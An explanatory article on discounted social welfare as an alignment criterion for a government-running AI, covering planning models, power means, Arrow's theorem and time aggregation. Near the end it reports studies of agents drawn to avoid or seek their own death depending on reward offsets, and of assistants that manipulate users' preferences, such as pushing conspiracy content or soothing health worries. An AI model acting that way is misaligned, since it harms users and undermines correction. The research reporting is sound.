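# Cumulative discounted social welfare as a criterion for long-horizon AI decisions

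## What the criterion says and how it is computed

Cumulative discounted social welfare is a way of ranking a society's possible futures. It assigns each state of the society one number for how well off people are in it, multiplies each number by a weight that shrinks the further in the future the state occurs, and adds up the results. Futures with larger totals rank higher. Discounted sums are common in the study of planning under uncertainty, a field shared by computer science, economics and operations research. Their use in that field goes back to work by Richard Bellman in 1957 and Ronald Howard in 1960.

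An AI system that made public decisions would need a standard for choosing between them. A parliament that sets tax rates and public spending can absorb only a fraction of the relevant economic data. An AI system might do better, but only if it pursued the right aim. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) proposes the discounted sum of social welfare as that aim, and uses it to define when such a system is aligned, meaning that it acts in the interest of the people it decides for.

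### States, actions and policies

The definition rests on a standard model of decisions under uncertainty, the Markov decision process. At each discrete time step, the system is in some state, an agent (whoever or whatever makes the decisions) picks an action, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) illustrates the model with an office robot. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it might succeed 90% of the time and stay where it is the other 10%. Mail may also arrive during the move, which the robot cannot control, and the model includes the chance of that in the same probabilities.

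A state is a full description of a society's members and their surroundings at one time step. The actions are the decisions that people have delegated to the AI, such as setting the level of a tax. The transition probabilities account for everything else that can happen between two steps, including harvests and citizens' private choices.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, once we know the present state and the action, earlier history doesn't improve our forecast of the next state. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, this assumption is about the model, not the society itself. If some part of a society's past affects its future, as old debts and exhausted mines do, the modeller can add it to the state, for example as the current level of public debt. This makes the model larger, since the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features in the description.

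A policy specifies which action the AI takes in each state, or the probabilities with which it chooses among several actions. A trajectory is an infinite sequence of states, one for each time step. Given a starting state and a policy, the model determines how likely each trajectory is, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing a probability distribution over trajectories.

### The formula

Let W(s) be the welfare of state s, a single number that depends on the utility of everyone in the society (their average, for instance). Let γ be the discount factor, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. For a trajectory that starts in s₀ and continues through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted welfare sum is

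$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,W(s_{t+1}) = W(s_1)+\gamma W(s_2)+\gamma^2 W(s_3)+\dots$$

The sum leaves out the starting state because no action can change it. The first state that the AI can influence has full weight, the next has weight γ, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, falling below 0.1 after 22 steps.

The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 in this case. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it roughly measures how many steps ahead still count. If welfare always lies between a lowest and a highest level, the discounted total is finite and lies between those levels multiplied by 1/(1−γ). Without discounting, the total over an infinite trajectory may have no bound, and Boutilier and colleagues describe a discount factor as the most common remedy. Berdoz and Wattenhofer give a different reason for discounting, which is that people prefer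 rewards now to rewards later.

Since the AI cannot know which trajectory will occur, the criterion uses an average over all of them, weighted by probability. The expected discounted welfare of a policy π from state s is

$$\mathcal{W}^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,W(s_{t+1})\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right].$$

### An example with two futures

Suppose the AI must choose between two courses of action whose outcomes are certain. In future A, welfare is 10 for the first five steps and 2 in every later step, as might happen if the society used up a resource it depends on. In future B, welfare is 6 in every step.

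Future A has welfare of 10 in each of the first five periods and 2 in every later period, so its discounted total is (10 − 8γ⁵)/(1 − γ). Future B's total is 6/(1 − γ). A has the higher total only when 10 − 8γ⁵ > 6, which requires γ⁵ < 1/2, or γ below about 0.871.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Score of A | Score of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 19.5 | 12 | A |
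| 0.8 | 5 | 36.9 | 30 | A |
| 0.95 | 20 | 76.2 | 120 | B |
| 0.99 | 100 | 239.2 | 600 | B |

The reversal occurs because A scores 4 points more than B at each of the first five steps and 4 points fewer at every later step, and γ determines how much those later steps count. At γ = 0.8, the weights add up to 3.36 for the first five steps and 1.64 for all later steps, so the early lead is worth 13.4 points and the later deficit 6.6. At γ = 0.95, the weights add up to 4.5 and 15.5, so the later deficit outweighs the early lead. Without discounting, B's total would equal A's after ten steps and exceed it from then on.

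Neither society changes from one row of the table to the next. Even an analyst who knows both futures completely and with certainty cannot rank them until someone chooses γ.

### From the sum to a definition of alignment

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call an autonomous agent aligned if and only if each of its actions maximises expected discounted welfare. An agent that falls even slightly short of the best policy is therefore not aligned. Whether an agent is aligned also depends on the choice of W and γ. For example, an AI that steers the society into future A is aligned if γ is 0.8 but misaligned if γ is 0.95.

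Berdoz and Wattenhofer wanted a definition of alignment that people could apply before deploying an AI system. Every measure they knew of worked after the fact, treating a system as aligned as long as nobody had caught it misbehaving, for example in red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They consider this insufficient for government. They argue that a society would not trust a human policymaker with hidden motives and no track record, and that a single bad decision by an AI system could do more harm than all its good decisions had done good. Holding a deceptive AI to account afterwards is also harder than holding a person to account.

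Such a standard requires a definition of alignment in terms of measurable quantities, which the discounted sum is meant to supply. It also requires knowledge of how the available actions would affect society, and this knowledge must not come from the agent under examination. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume that a world model provides it by estimating the probability of each next state given the current state and an action. Their December 2024 slides divide the work of government into the same two parts, predicting the effects of each possible course of action and then selecting the one with the most welfare.

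The definition alone cannot show whether a given black-box system is aligned. One has to either derive the policy from the calculation or use the calculation to screen the actions that the system proposes, and the paper develops both approaches. Both are only as reliable as the world model and welfare numbers they use. The criterion also does not cover the alignment of generated text, which Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat as a separate problem because judgements about the meaning of text are qualitative and subjective.

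A numerical standard lets us measure misalignment as the welfare lost compared with the best policy or some other baseline. *Steering the Herd* (2025) simulates a planner, in some runs a large language model, that influences the precision of the information that a group of agents learns from. Social welfare is the total expected discounted utility of all the agents, and planners with a biased aim lowered it by 40 to 50%.

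The definition counts only the average outcome, which is more contentious. If γ is again 0.95, a third course of action with a 95% chance of welfare 7 forever and a 5% chance of a collapse to welfare 1 forever has an expected score of 134. The steady future B scores 120, so an aligned agent would have to take the gamble. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) rejects this way of choosing. It evaluates the whole distribution of outcomes under each policy and excludes policies that exceed declared limits on risk. In one of its examples, the policy with the highest expected utility exceeds these limits, and a more cautious policy with slightly lower expected utility replaces it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also sets limits, but on the harm to any individual or group, and maximises the sum of people's utilities within them.

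A defender of the plain average can fairly reply that W should already express how bad a collapse is. But this requires measuring welfare well enough to compare the sizes of losses and gains. With these odds, B comes out ahead only if the drop from 6 to the collapsed state is more than 19 times as large as the gain from 6 to 7.

### Why known planning methods apply

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's Lemma 1 connects the criterion to the ordinary theory of Markov decision processes, so computing the criterion does not require listing infinitely many infinite trajectories.

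In that theory each state and action comes with a reward, and the value function V of a policy gives the expected discounted sum of rewards from each starting state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer define a social Markov decision process, in which the reward for an action is the expected welfare of the state that follows:

$$r(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s').$$

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. If an action has a 0.3 probability of leading to a state with welfare 10 and a 0.7 probability of leading to one with welfare 2, its reward is 4.4. By Lemma 1, the value function of this process equals the expected discounted welfare of the policy.

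The proof substitutes the reward, which is the mean welfare of the next state given the current state and action, into the value function. The term for step t is then γᵗ times the mean of this reward over all the states and actions that may occur at step t. By the tower property of conditional expectations, that mean equals the mean welfare at step t + 1. Adding up the terms for all t gives the formula for expected discounted welfare.

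The mathematics is easy, and the benefit lies in what it makes available. Value functions obey a recursion, which for the social process reads

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,W(s')+\gamma V^{\pi}(s')\,\right].$$

In words, the value of a state is the expected welfare of the next state plus γ times the expected value of being there. We can apply this to future A at γ = 0.8. Once only steps of welfare 2 remain, the value is 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10. One step earlier it is 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 18. Four more rounds of the same calculation give 24.4, 29.5, 33.6 and finally 36.9, the score in the table. An agent with a choice of actions does the same and at each state keeps the action with the highest result. (The state has to record how much of the resource is left, or the model could not tell the fifth good step from the first.)

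The best policy can then depend on the current state alone. This simplification depends on using the same discount factor for everyone. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) proves that when each person has their own factor in a similar welfare sum, the best policy may also have to depend on how much time has passed.

Researchers have tried this approach in simulated economies. In *ADAGE* (2025), a simulated government learns to set taxes, with household welfare as its reward at each step. It raised welfare well above the level of a free market without such taxes, and the gain came from households working less. A planner of this kind pursues welfare as its designers define it, even if output falls. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) gives its tax planner a learned model of how people respond, and judges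 the result by equality multiplied by productivity rather than by a sum of discounted welfare.

In these experiments, the designers supply the economy and the welfare measure, and the planner can try out policies without harming anyone. Real governments lack these advantages, and trial and error on a society is expensive and sometimes impossible. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's agent therefore plans with an approximate world model and asks a sample of citizens to rate the states the model predicts. They prove that a nearly optimal policy exists if the model is accurate enough.

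The definition assumes that the population, each person's utility for a given state, and the function that turns utilities into state welfare all stay fixed over time. It also assumes that utilities have a lower and an upper bound and that one discount factor applies to everyone.

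## From individual utilities to the welfare of a state

The criterion needs one number W(s) for each state, but a change of state usually helps some people and harms others. Berdoz and Wattenhofer combine people's utilities with a power mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent q. For N people with utilities u₁(s) to u_N(s), it is

$$W_q(s)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}u_i(s)^q\right)^{1/q}.$$

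With q = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average. The formula is undefined at q = 0 and at infinite q, so these cases are defined as limits. At q = 0, the power mean is the geometric mean, the N-th root of the product of all utilities. At q = −∞ it is the utility of the worst-off person, and at q = +∞ that of the best-off. Utilities generally have to be positive, because roots of negative numbers may not be real and negative powers of zero are undefined.

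Suppose a society of two people can be in a state with utilities (1, 9) or in a state with utilities (4, 4). The equal state has welfare 4 whatever q is. The welfare of the unequal state depends on q:

| q | −∞ | −1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | +∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of (1, 9) | 1 | 1.8 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 | 9 |

The two states tie at q = 1/2, and the equal state ranks higher for any lower q. The exponent q determines how much more a small gain counts when it goes to the worse-off person. In the state (1, 9), a small gain to the worse-off person counts 9 to the power 1 − q times as much as the same gain to the better-off person. This ratio is 1 for the average, 3 at q = 1/2, 9 for the geometric mean and 81 at q = −1.

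The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one should raise welfare. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that power means satisfy this principle for every q below 1. When q is above 1, such a transfer lowers welfare. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition also permits q above 1, so an AI that widened inequality for its own sake could count as aligned.

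The worst-off rule has the opposite problem, since gains to everyone else leave W unchanged. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) rejects it because its solutions may waste opportunities to help others. Leximin fixes this by breaking ties with the utility of the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. But no single real number can represent the leximin ranking, so it cannot enter a discounted sum. The 2020 paper instead uses the generalized Gini function, which sorts utilities from lowest to highest and adds them up with positive, decreasing weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also chooses this function, because it rewards every gain, treats people alike and favours equality. With weights 2/3 and 1/3, the state (1, 9) scores 3.67, slightly less than the equal state.

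### Which comparisons each rule needs

A citizen who reports a utility of 9 may be no better off than one who reports 1, if the two use the scale differently. The usual approach, which the economist Amartya Sen pioneered, is to specify which changes to the numbers would preserve all the real information. A sound rule ranks states the same way before and after any such change.

Average utility is higher in (1, 9) than in (4, 4), because moving to the equal state raises the first person's utility by 3 and lowers the second person's by 5. Adding 100 to the first person's utility in both states changes neither these differences nor the ranking. Doubling the first person's utilities raises their gain to 6 and reverses the ranking. So ranking states by average utility requires a common unit for people's gains and losses, but not a common zero.

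The worst-off rule requires us to compare utility levels, meaning whether one person in one state is better off than another person in another state. Squaring everyone's utility distorts all the differences, but (4, 4) still ranks higher.

The geometric mean instead requires a meaningful zero point on each person's scale, but not a common unit. It ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9) by 4 to 3, but adding 10 to everyone's utility in both states reverses the ranking, since (11, 19) scores about 14.5 and (14, 14) scores 14. Doubling the first person's utilities multiplies both scores by √2, which leaves the ranking unchanged. At q = 1/2, the original two states tie, and the same doubling breaks the tie. Every finite exponent other than 0 and 1 requires both a meaningful zero and a common unit, so that it makes sense to describe one person as twice as well off as another. Nebel (2024) considers a ratio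 scale of this kind the strongest on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

In their appendix, Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the economist Kevin Roberts's 1980 results to match each kind of information with the power means it allows. They require the rule for ranking states to handle any combination of utilities and treat people alike. It must rank one state above another if everyone is better off in the first (weak Pareto), and its ranking of two states must depend only on people's utilities in those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

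| What we can compare between people | Changes that lose no information | Power means allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A separate unit and a separate shift for each person | None |
| Gains and losses | A new common unit, a separate shift for each person | q = 1 |
| Levels | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | q = −∞ or +∞ |
| Levels, gains and losses | A new common unit, a common shift | q = 1, −∞ or +∞ |
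| Ratios of levels as well | A new common unit only | Any q |

The last three rows need further conditions. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that when only levels are comparable, a rule can also rank states by the utility of the median person, or of whoever holds any other fixed position in the order of utilities. To single out the worst-off, a rule must also give people with lower utility at least as much weight as people with higher utility, as Roberts (2006) describes in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*.

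When levels, gains and losses are all comparable, the generalized Gini function also qualifies, although it is not a power mean. Excluding it requires separability, the condition that people who are equally well off in two states do not affect how those states rank. The ratio-scale row also depends on separability. Separability is a substantial ethical commitment because it prevents a rule from judging a person's gain by how it changes their position relative to others.

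Even without separability, full comparability of levels and differences leaves little room for views about inequality. Roberts gives the example of a two-person society that considers (8, 14) exactly as good as (10, 10). If the differences from 10 are halved or doubled, the society must also consider (9, 12) and (6, 18) exactly as good as (10, 10). It therefore cannot become more averse to inequality as inequality grows, unless utilities are measured on a ratio scale or against some other independent yardstick.

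### Arrow's theorem

The first row of the table is Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem. Arrow assumed that we know only how each person ranks the states. He proved that, with three or more states, no rule can then produce a consistent ranking in every case, satisfy weak Pareto and independence, and avoid a dictator, meaning one person whose strict preferences always prevail.

The proof is short for two people and a rule that depends only on utilities. Suppose the first person prefers (4, 4) and the second prefers (1, 9). Only each person's own ranking matters, so we can replace either person's numbers with any others in the same order, and this lets us turn this disagreement into any other disagreement between them. The rule must therefore settle every disagreement in the same way, either for the first person, for the second, or as a tie. It can't always be a tie, because (1, 9) would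 then tie with both (4, 4) and (3, 3), so those two would have to tie with each other even though both people are better off in (4, 4). The rule must therefore side with the same person in every disagreement, which makes that person a dictator.

Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when we measure how strongly people feel, each on their own scale. Independence requires us to compare two states using only people's utilities in those states, which gives us two numbers per person. By changing the unit and zero of a person's scale, we can turn those two numbers into any other two in the same order. Only the order carries information, as in Arrow's original problem.

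Once levels are comparable, any rescaling must be the same for both people, and the first step of the proof fails. For example, no common rescaling turns the disagreement between (1, 9) and (4, 4) into one between (8, 1) and (6, 2), so a rule may treat the two differently. The worst-off rule ranks (4, 4) above (1, 9), as the first person does, and (6, 2) above (8, 1), as the second person does, so neither person is a dictator. For welfare, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* attributes the impossibility to the lack of comparisons between people.

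Another option is to give up independence, as the Borda rule does. It assigns each state points for its place in each person's ranking and adds them up. Roberts interprets this as a utilitarian's best guess when rankings are the only evidence. But the comparison of two states depends on how people rank other states, so a change of opinion about a third state can reverse it.

A government AI that used any power mean except the geometric mean would need a basis for comparing different people's utilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer have citizens report utilities between a fixed minimum and maximum, but they warn that these bounds alone do not make the reports comparable. One could stipulate that everyone's best state is equally good for them and everyone's worst equally bad. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that expensive tastes and learned low expectations distort comparisons tied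 to people's most and least preferred outcomes. Comparisons are easier to defend if welfare consists of resources or capabilities that others can observe than if it consists of private feelings.

Rough comparisons can still settle some cases. By the average, (1, 9) ranks above (4, 4) as long as a unit of utility for the first person is worth less than 5/3 of a unit for the second. If we are confident that the true ratio is below 1.5, we don't need its exact value. In larger groups, knowing only whose utility changes more may not be enough. Suppose one person gains more than either of two others loses. If the losses are 4 and 3, a gain of 9 raises the total, but a gain of 5 lowers it.

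### Adding up people first or time first

The criterion combines people's utilities within each state and then adds up the results over time. One could also add up each person's discounted utilities over time, which gives a number for how well that person's life goes, and then combine the lives:

$$\text{people first: }\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,W_q\big(u_1(s_{t+1}),\dots,u_N(s_{t+1})\big)$$

$$\text{time first: }W_q\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u_1(s_{t+1}),\;\dots,\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u_N(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

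Let γ be 0.9 and consider three futures for two people. In future X their utilities alternate between (9, 1) and (1, 9), starting with (9, 1). In future Y both always have a utility of 4. In future Z the first person always has 9 and the second always has 1.

In X, the first person's total is 9 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 9 + …, which equals (9 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81), or about 52.1. The second person's total is (1 + 8.1)/0.19, or about 47.9. In Y, each person's total is 4/0.1 = 40. In Z, the totals are 90 and 10.

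| Rule | Order | X (turns) | Y (equal) | Z (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Either | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | People first | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Geometric mean | Time first | 50.0 | 40 | 30 |
| Worst-off | People first | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Worst-off | Time first | 47.9 | 40 | 10 |

Judged by the worst-off person in each state, Y beats X by 40 to 10. Judged by the worst-off life, X beats Y by 47.9 to 40. The geometric mean reverses in the same way. The average does not, because we can add up a table of numbers by rows or by columns:

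$$\sum_{t}\gamma^t\,\frac1N\sum_i u_i(s_{t+1})=\frac1N\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^t u_i(s_{t+1}).$$

This step requires everyone to have the same γ. For any q below 1, the time-first score is at least as high as the people-first score, and the two can differ only if people's relative positions change over time.

The main argument for putting time first is that both people are better off in X than in Y by their own discounted totals, which are each above 40 in X. Yet the people-first worst-off rule ranks Y higher. Weak Pareto holds for each single state under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition, but only q = 1 guarantees it for whole lives.

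Aggregating over people first also gives X and Z the same score, whatever q is, because every state in X has the same utilities as a state in Z, apart from who has which. An AI that kept one person at the bottom forever would score as well as one that made the two take turns, even if its designers had chosen the worst-off rule out of concern for people at the bottom.

Work on fairness in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from rewards, often totals each user's rewards over time before combining them across users. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* applies a power mean to the users' discounted totals. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sums each user's rewards over a fixed number of steps and considers the minimum, the generalized Gini function and the product of the totals.

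The case for aggregating over people first is that later plenty does not always make up for present hardship. If a time step is a day, X resembles a rota for night shifts, and ranking it below Y seems wrong. If a step is twenty years, one person spends two decades in misery before things improve, and many people would object even if the lifetime total were higher. Time-first totals reflect such waits only through the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, the worst-off life is better under X than under Y if each turn lasts at most four steps. With five-step turns, the worse life under X is worth 39.7, which is less than under Y.

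Time-first scores also depend on treating the population as fixed. Berdoz and Wattenhofer assume this, so everyone in their model lives as long as the trajectory. In a society with births and deaths, the life with the lowest total utility could be the shortest one, however good it was while it lasted.

### Chance raises the same problem

Suppose a coin toss at the start decides which of the two people gets 9 at every step and which gets 1. Before the toss, each person expects a total of 50, but afterwards one of them has a total of only 10. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish ex ante criteria, which respect people's preferences before the uncertainty resolves, from ex post criteria, which assess the situation afterwards. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) applies the distinction to choosing the location of a facility, where the highest expected cost for any one person can be much lower than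 the expected cost for whoever is worst off once the location is known.

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, shows which rules avoid the problem. He proved that a rule must be utilitarian if it satisfies Pareto optimality and linearity, which roughly means that the result is the same whether society chooses before or after the uncertainty resolves. If we weaken linearity to concavity and add independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must be either utilitarian or egalitarian. The theorems concern uncertainty, not calendar time, but the arithmetic is similar because discount weights multiplied by 1 − γ sum to 1, as probabilities do, and the average is linear in both cases.

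Methods that agree about X can disagree about the coin toss. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* applies its welfare measures to each person's value function, which already averages over chance, so under the worst-off rule the toss scores 50 and beats Y. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* maximises the expected welfare of the totals people actually receive, which gives the toss 10, the same score as under Berdoz and Wattenhofer's criterion. Anyone who accepts turn-taking but rejects a lottery for lifelong privilege has reason to add up each person's utility over time, apply the welfare measure to those totals, and only then average over chance.

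That order makes planning harder. If welfare is combined across people first, each state has its own welfare number, and the AI can choose the best action from the current state alone. If it is combined over time first and over chance last, the AI may also have to remember what each person has had so far. Suppose an AI can choose (9, 1) or (1, 9) at each step and maximises the worst-off person's lifetime welfare, counted from the present onwards. Swapping the two people in a best plan gives an equally good plan, so the AI may start with (9, 1) and intend to compensate the second person later. If it forgets the past and replans at the next step, it may choose (9, 1) again. It can keep postponing the compensation forever and end up in Z, even though every plan it made was fair.

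Taking each person's expected utility before combining utilities across people reduces the need for memory. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* proves that policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient in this case. In this example, tossing a fair coin at every step gives each person an expected total of 50. But the same paper finds that which policy is fair can depend on the state, so an AI that re-evaluates an initially fair policy later may no longer judge it fair.

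## Comparing welfare at different times

To rank states, W only has to give better states higher numbers. Adding up welfare over time also requires the sizes of gains and losses to be comparable across times, because a gain at one time can then offset a loss at another.

Consider two welfare functions, the geometric mean of people's utilities and the logarithm of that mean. The logarithm rises whenever the mean does, so both functions rank any two states in the same way. In one future the geometric mean alternates between 16 and 1, starting with 16. In another it is always 7. With γ = 0.9, the two functions disagree about which future is better:

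| Welfare function | Alternating future | Constant future | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | (16 + 0.9)/0.19 = 88.9 | 7/0.1 = 70 | Alternating |
| Its natural logarithm | 2.77/0.19 = 14.6 | 1.95/0.1 = 19.5 | Constant |

Suppose one society's welfare alternates between 16 and 1, starting at 16, while another's stays at 7, and the discount factor is 0.9 per period. To match the alternating society, the steady one would need a welfare level of 8.9 if we sum discounted welfare, but only 4.3 if we sum the discounted logarithm of welfare. The first method therefore ranks the alternating society higher, and the second ranks the steady one higher. Chance produces the same disagreement. A fair coin toss between welfare levels of 16 and 1 has an average welfare of 8.5, which is more than 7, but an average logarithm of 1.39, which is less than the logarithm of 7, 1.95.

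In their appendix, Berdoz and Wattenhofer treat the sum of log utilities and the geometric mean as the same rule, which is correct for ranking states. But their definition of alignment uses a discounted sum of the power mean (here the geometric mean). An AI that used the sum of log utilities instead would rank every state the same way but could still choose different policies.

The choice of function needs an ethical argument. Better data on utilities would not settle it, because each function's ranking of the two futures stays the same even if we change the unit of one person's utilities. One argument for the geometric mean is that it equals everyone's utility when all are equally well off. If everyone in the alternating society has 16 and 1 by turns, each person's discounted total is 88.9, against 70 in the steady society, yet the logarithm ranks the steady society higher. Someone who thinks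 a period of plenty cannot make up for a period of misery may accept that ranking.

Replacing W with aW + b, where a is positive, does not change the ranking of never-ending futures, because it turns each future's total S into aS + b/(1−γ). If every stream of welfare levels within some range is possible, no other kind of change to W preserves the whole ranking. The criterion therefore needs a cardinal scale, one on which ratios of differences are meaningful.

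The worst-off rule can rank states without such a scale, since it only compares levels. If levels are all we know, we can replace everyone's utility with its logarithm without losing information. But if the worst-off person's utility follows the two streams above, this replacement reverses the ranking of the futures. So when utilities are purely ordinal, discounting and summing the worst-off person's utility gives no fixed ranking of futures, even though the worst-off rule still ranks states. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's definition of alignment allows the worst-off rule to be used with purely ordinal utilities. Their existence theorem excludes this, but only because a random sample of citizens may miss the worst-off person. Their assumption about time also concerns only levels: if a person's utility is at least as high in one state now as in another state later, then so is their welfare.

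Ordinal information can settle some comparisons. One future is at least as good as another on every increasing scale if, for each welfare level, the steps at which it reaches that level have at least as much total discount weight as the steps at which the other does. Neither future in the example passes this test. The constant future fails because it never reaches 16, which the alternating future reaches at steps with a total weight of 5.3. The alternating future fails because it reaches 7 only at those same steps, while the constant future reaches 7 at every step, for a total weight of 10.

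### Futures that end

Adding a constant to W does not change the ranking of futures if they all go on forever, but it can if some of them end. Suppose W is the average utility, and add c to every utility. The discounted sum rises by c/(1−γ) for a future that never ends, but by only c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ) for one in which the society dies out after T steps, if the empty steps afterwards count as 0.

Say that citizens rate their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and γ is 0.9. In one future the society survives forever with welfare 2. In the other it has welfare 6 for five steps and then dies out. Relabelling the survey changes which is better:

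| Labels on the survey | Survival | Five good steps, then extinction | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 20 | 24.6 | Extinction |
| 1 to 11 | 30 | 28.7 | Survival |
| −5 to 5 | −30 | 4.1 | Extinction |

With the last set of labels, even immediate extinction, which scores 0, beats survival. If W is the logarithm of the geometric mean, changing the unit of utility is enough to reverse the ranking. Extinction wins by 7.3 to 6.9 in the original unit, but doubling everyone's utility makes survival win by 13.9 to 10.2.

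Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, derive the same effect for an agent's own death. They show that, for an idealised agent that maximises expected discounted reward, death is equivalent to entering a state with reward 0 forever. If the agent knows its environment and receives no negative rewards, it avoids any action that means certain immediate death. If the designers shift all rewards below zero, it seeks such actions.

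The effect also distorts tests of learning algorithms. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes one in which an agent can either end the task early or alternate between two states until time runs out. Each step earns +1 in one version of the task and −1 in the other. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards ending early does well in the second version without learning anything about the task.

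A remedy is to treat the end as a state with its own welfare level e. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) does this for agents that learn by imitating an expert. In the notation used here, a future that ends after T steps then scores

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tW(s_{t+1})+\frac{\gamma^T e}{1-\gamma}.$$

In the first row of the table, extinction now scores 24.6 + 5.9e, so survival scores higher if e is below about −0.77. Relabelling the survey no longer affects the comparison as long as e is relabelled in the same way as the other values. Setting e still requires deciding how a world without the society compares with the states in which it exists. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* infers e from whether the expert's demonstrations lead to the end state, but a planner for a society has no comparable demonstrations.

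Asking people to compare futures of equal length does not help to locate the zero point of welfare. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) examines the common method of inferring rewards from choices between two short stretches of behaviour. The method assumes that the probability of each choice depends on the difference between the two total rewards. If the stretches are equally long, a constant added to every step cancels out, so even unlimited data would not reveal it. The paper proves that the method can fail to recover the right policies when behaviour can last for different lengths of time. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) finds that such an undetermined constant can decide whether ending a task is desirable. It solves this by adding endless steps with reward 0 after each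 ending. The social equivalent would be to ask citizens to compare some years in a given state of society with the same number of years in which nobody exists.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model leaves out extinction. If we added it at welfare 0, any surviving society would rank above it, however miserable, because every utility is positive and no citizen could report a life worse than not existing. The mathematical reasons for keeping utilities positive are no reason to think that life stops being worth living at zero.

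### When people's preferences change

Adding up welfare over time also requires measuring it the same way throughout. Berdoz and Wattenhofer keep utility functions fixed because acting in a society's best interests becomes ill-defined if those interests evolve. They concede that this assumption is open to challenge but do not see how to model evolving preferences. The problem is harder if the AI's own decisions, such as those on schooling or public information, affect what people want.

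*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover reward functions that change. Besides the state of the world, the model includes a person's cognitive state θ, which is everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same event can be good according to one and bad according to another.

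In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show a user called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates each exposure at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. At first he would want the AI never to show him such material, even if he came to believe it, but once converted he would want the AI always to show it. No policy is best by both evaluations. Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

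A full description of society could include what people want, so one might simply make θ part of the state. This restores a well-behaved model, but someone still has to decide which of a person's successive selves evaluates each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards or permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Making people easier to satisfy |
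| Final reward | The person as they are at the end, for every step | Any influence that wins approval in retrospect |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Enforcing wants that the person has since dropped |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | Influence that this person would favour, but no improvement on how they would have developed anyway |
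| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the AI leaves the course of their preferences unchanged | Often little more than inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present person, one step ahead | Quick gains with delayed costs |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designers consider correct | Whatever that evaluation favours |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to hold | Only policies that all of them rate at least as high as inaction |

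The discounted welfare sum becomes a real-time objective if the state includes what people want and W uses the utilities they have in that state. In Bob's case, if doing nothing scores 0, constant exposure scores −100 + 100γ/(1−γ), which is positive for any γ above 1/2 and equals 800 at γ = 0.9. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the changed person's average reward can be higher than any average attainable without the change, then every optimal policy causes the change, given a long enough horizon. This is because the initial loss is finite, so the accumulating gains eventually exceed it.

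In their example of a milder form of the incentive, a woman called Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily. If the assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, soothing her worries about health may work better than encouraging good habits. Alice then ends up content with her unhealthy diet and no longer wants to change it.

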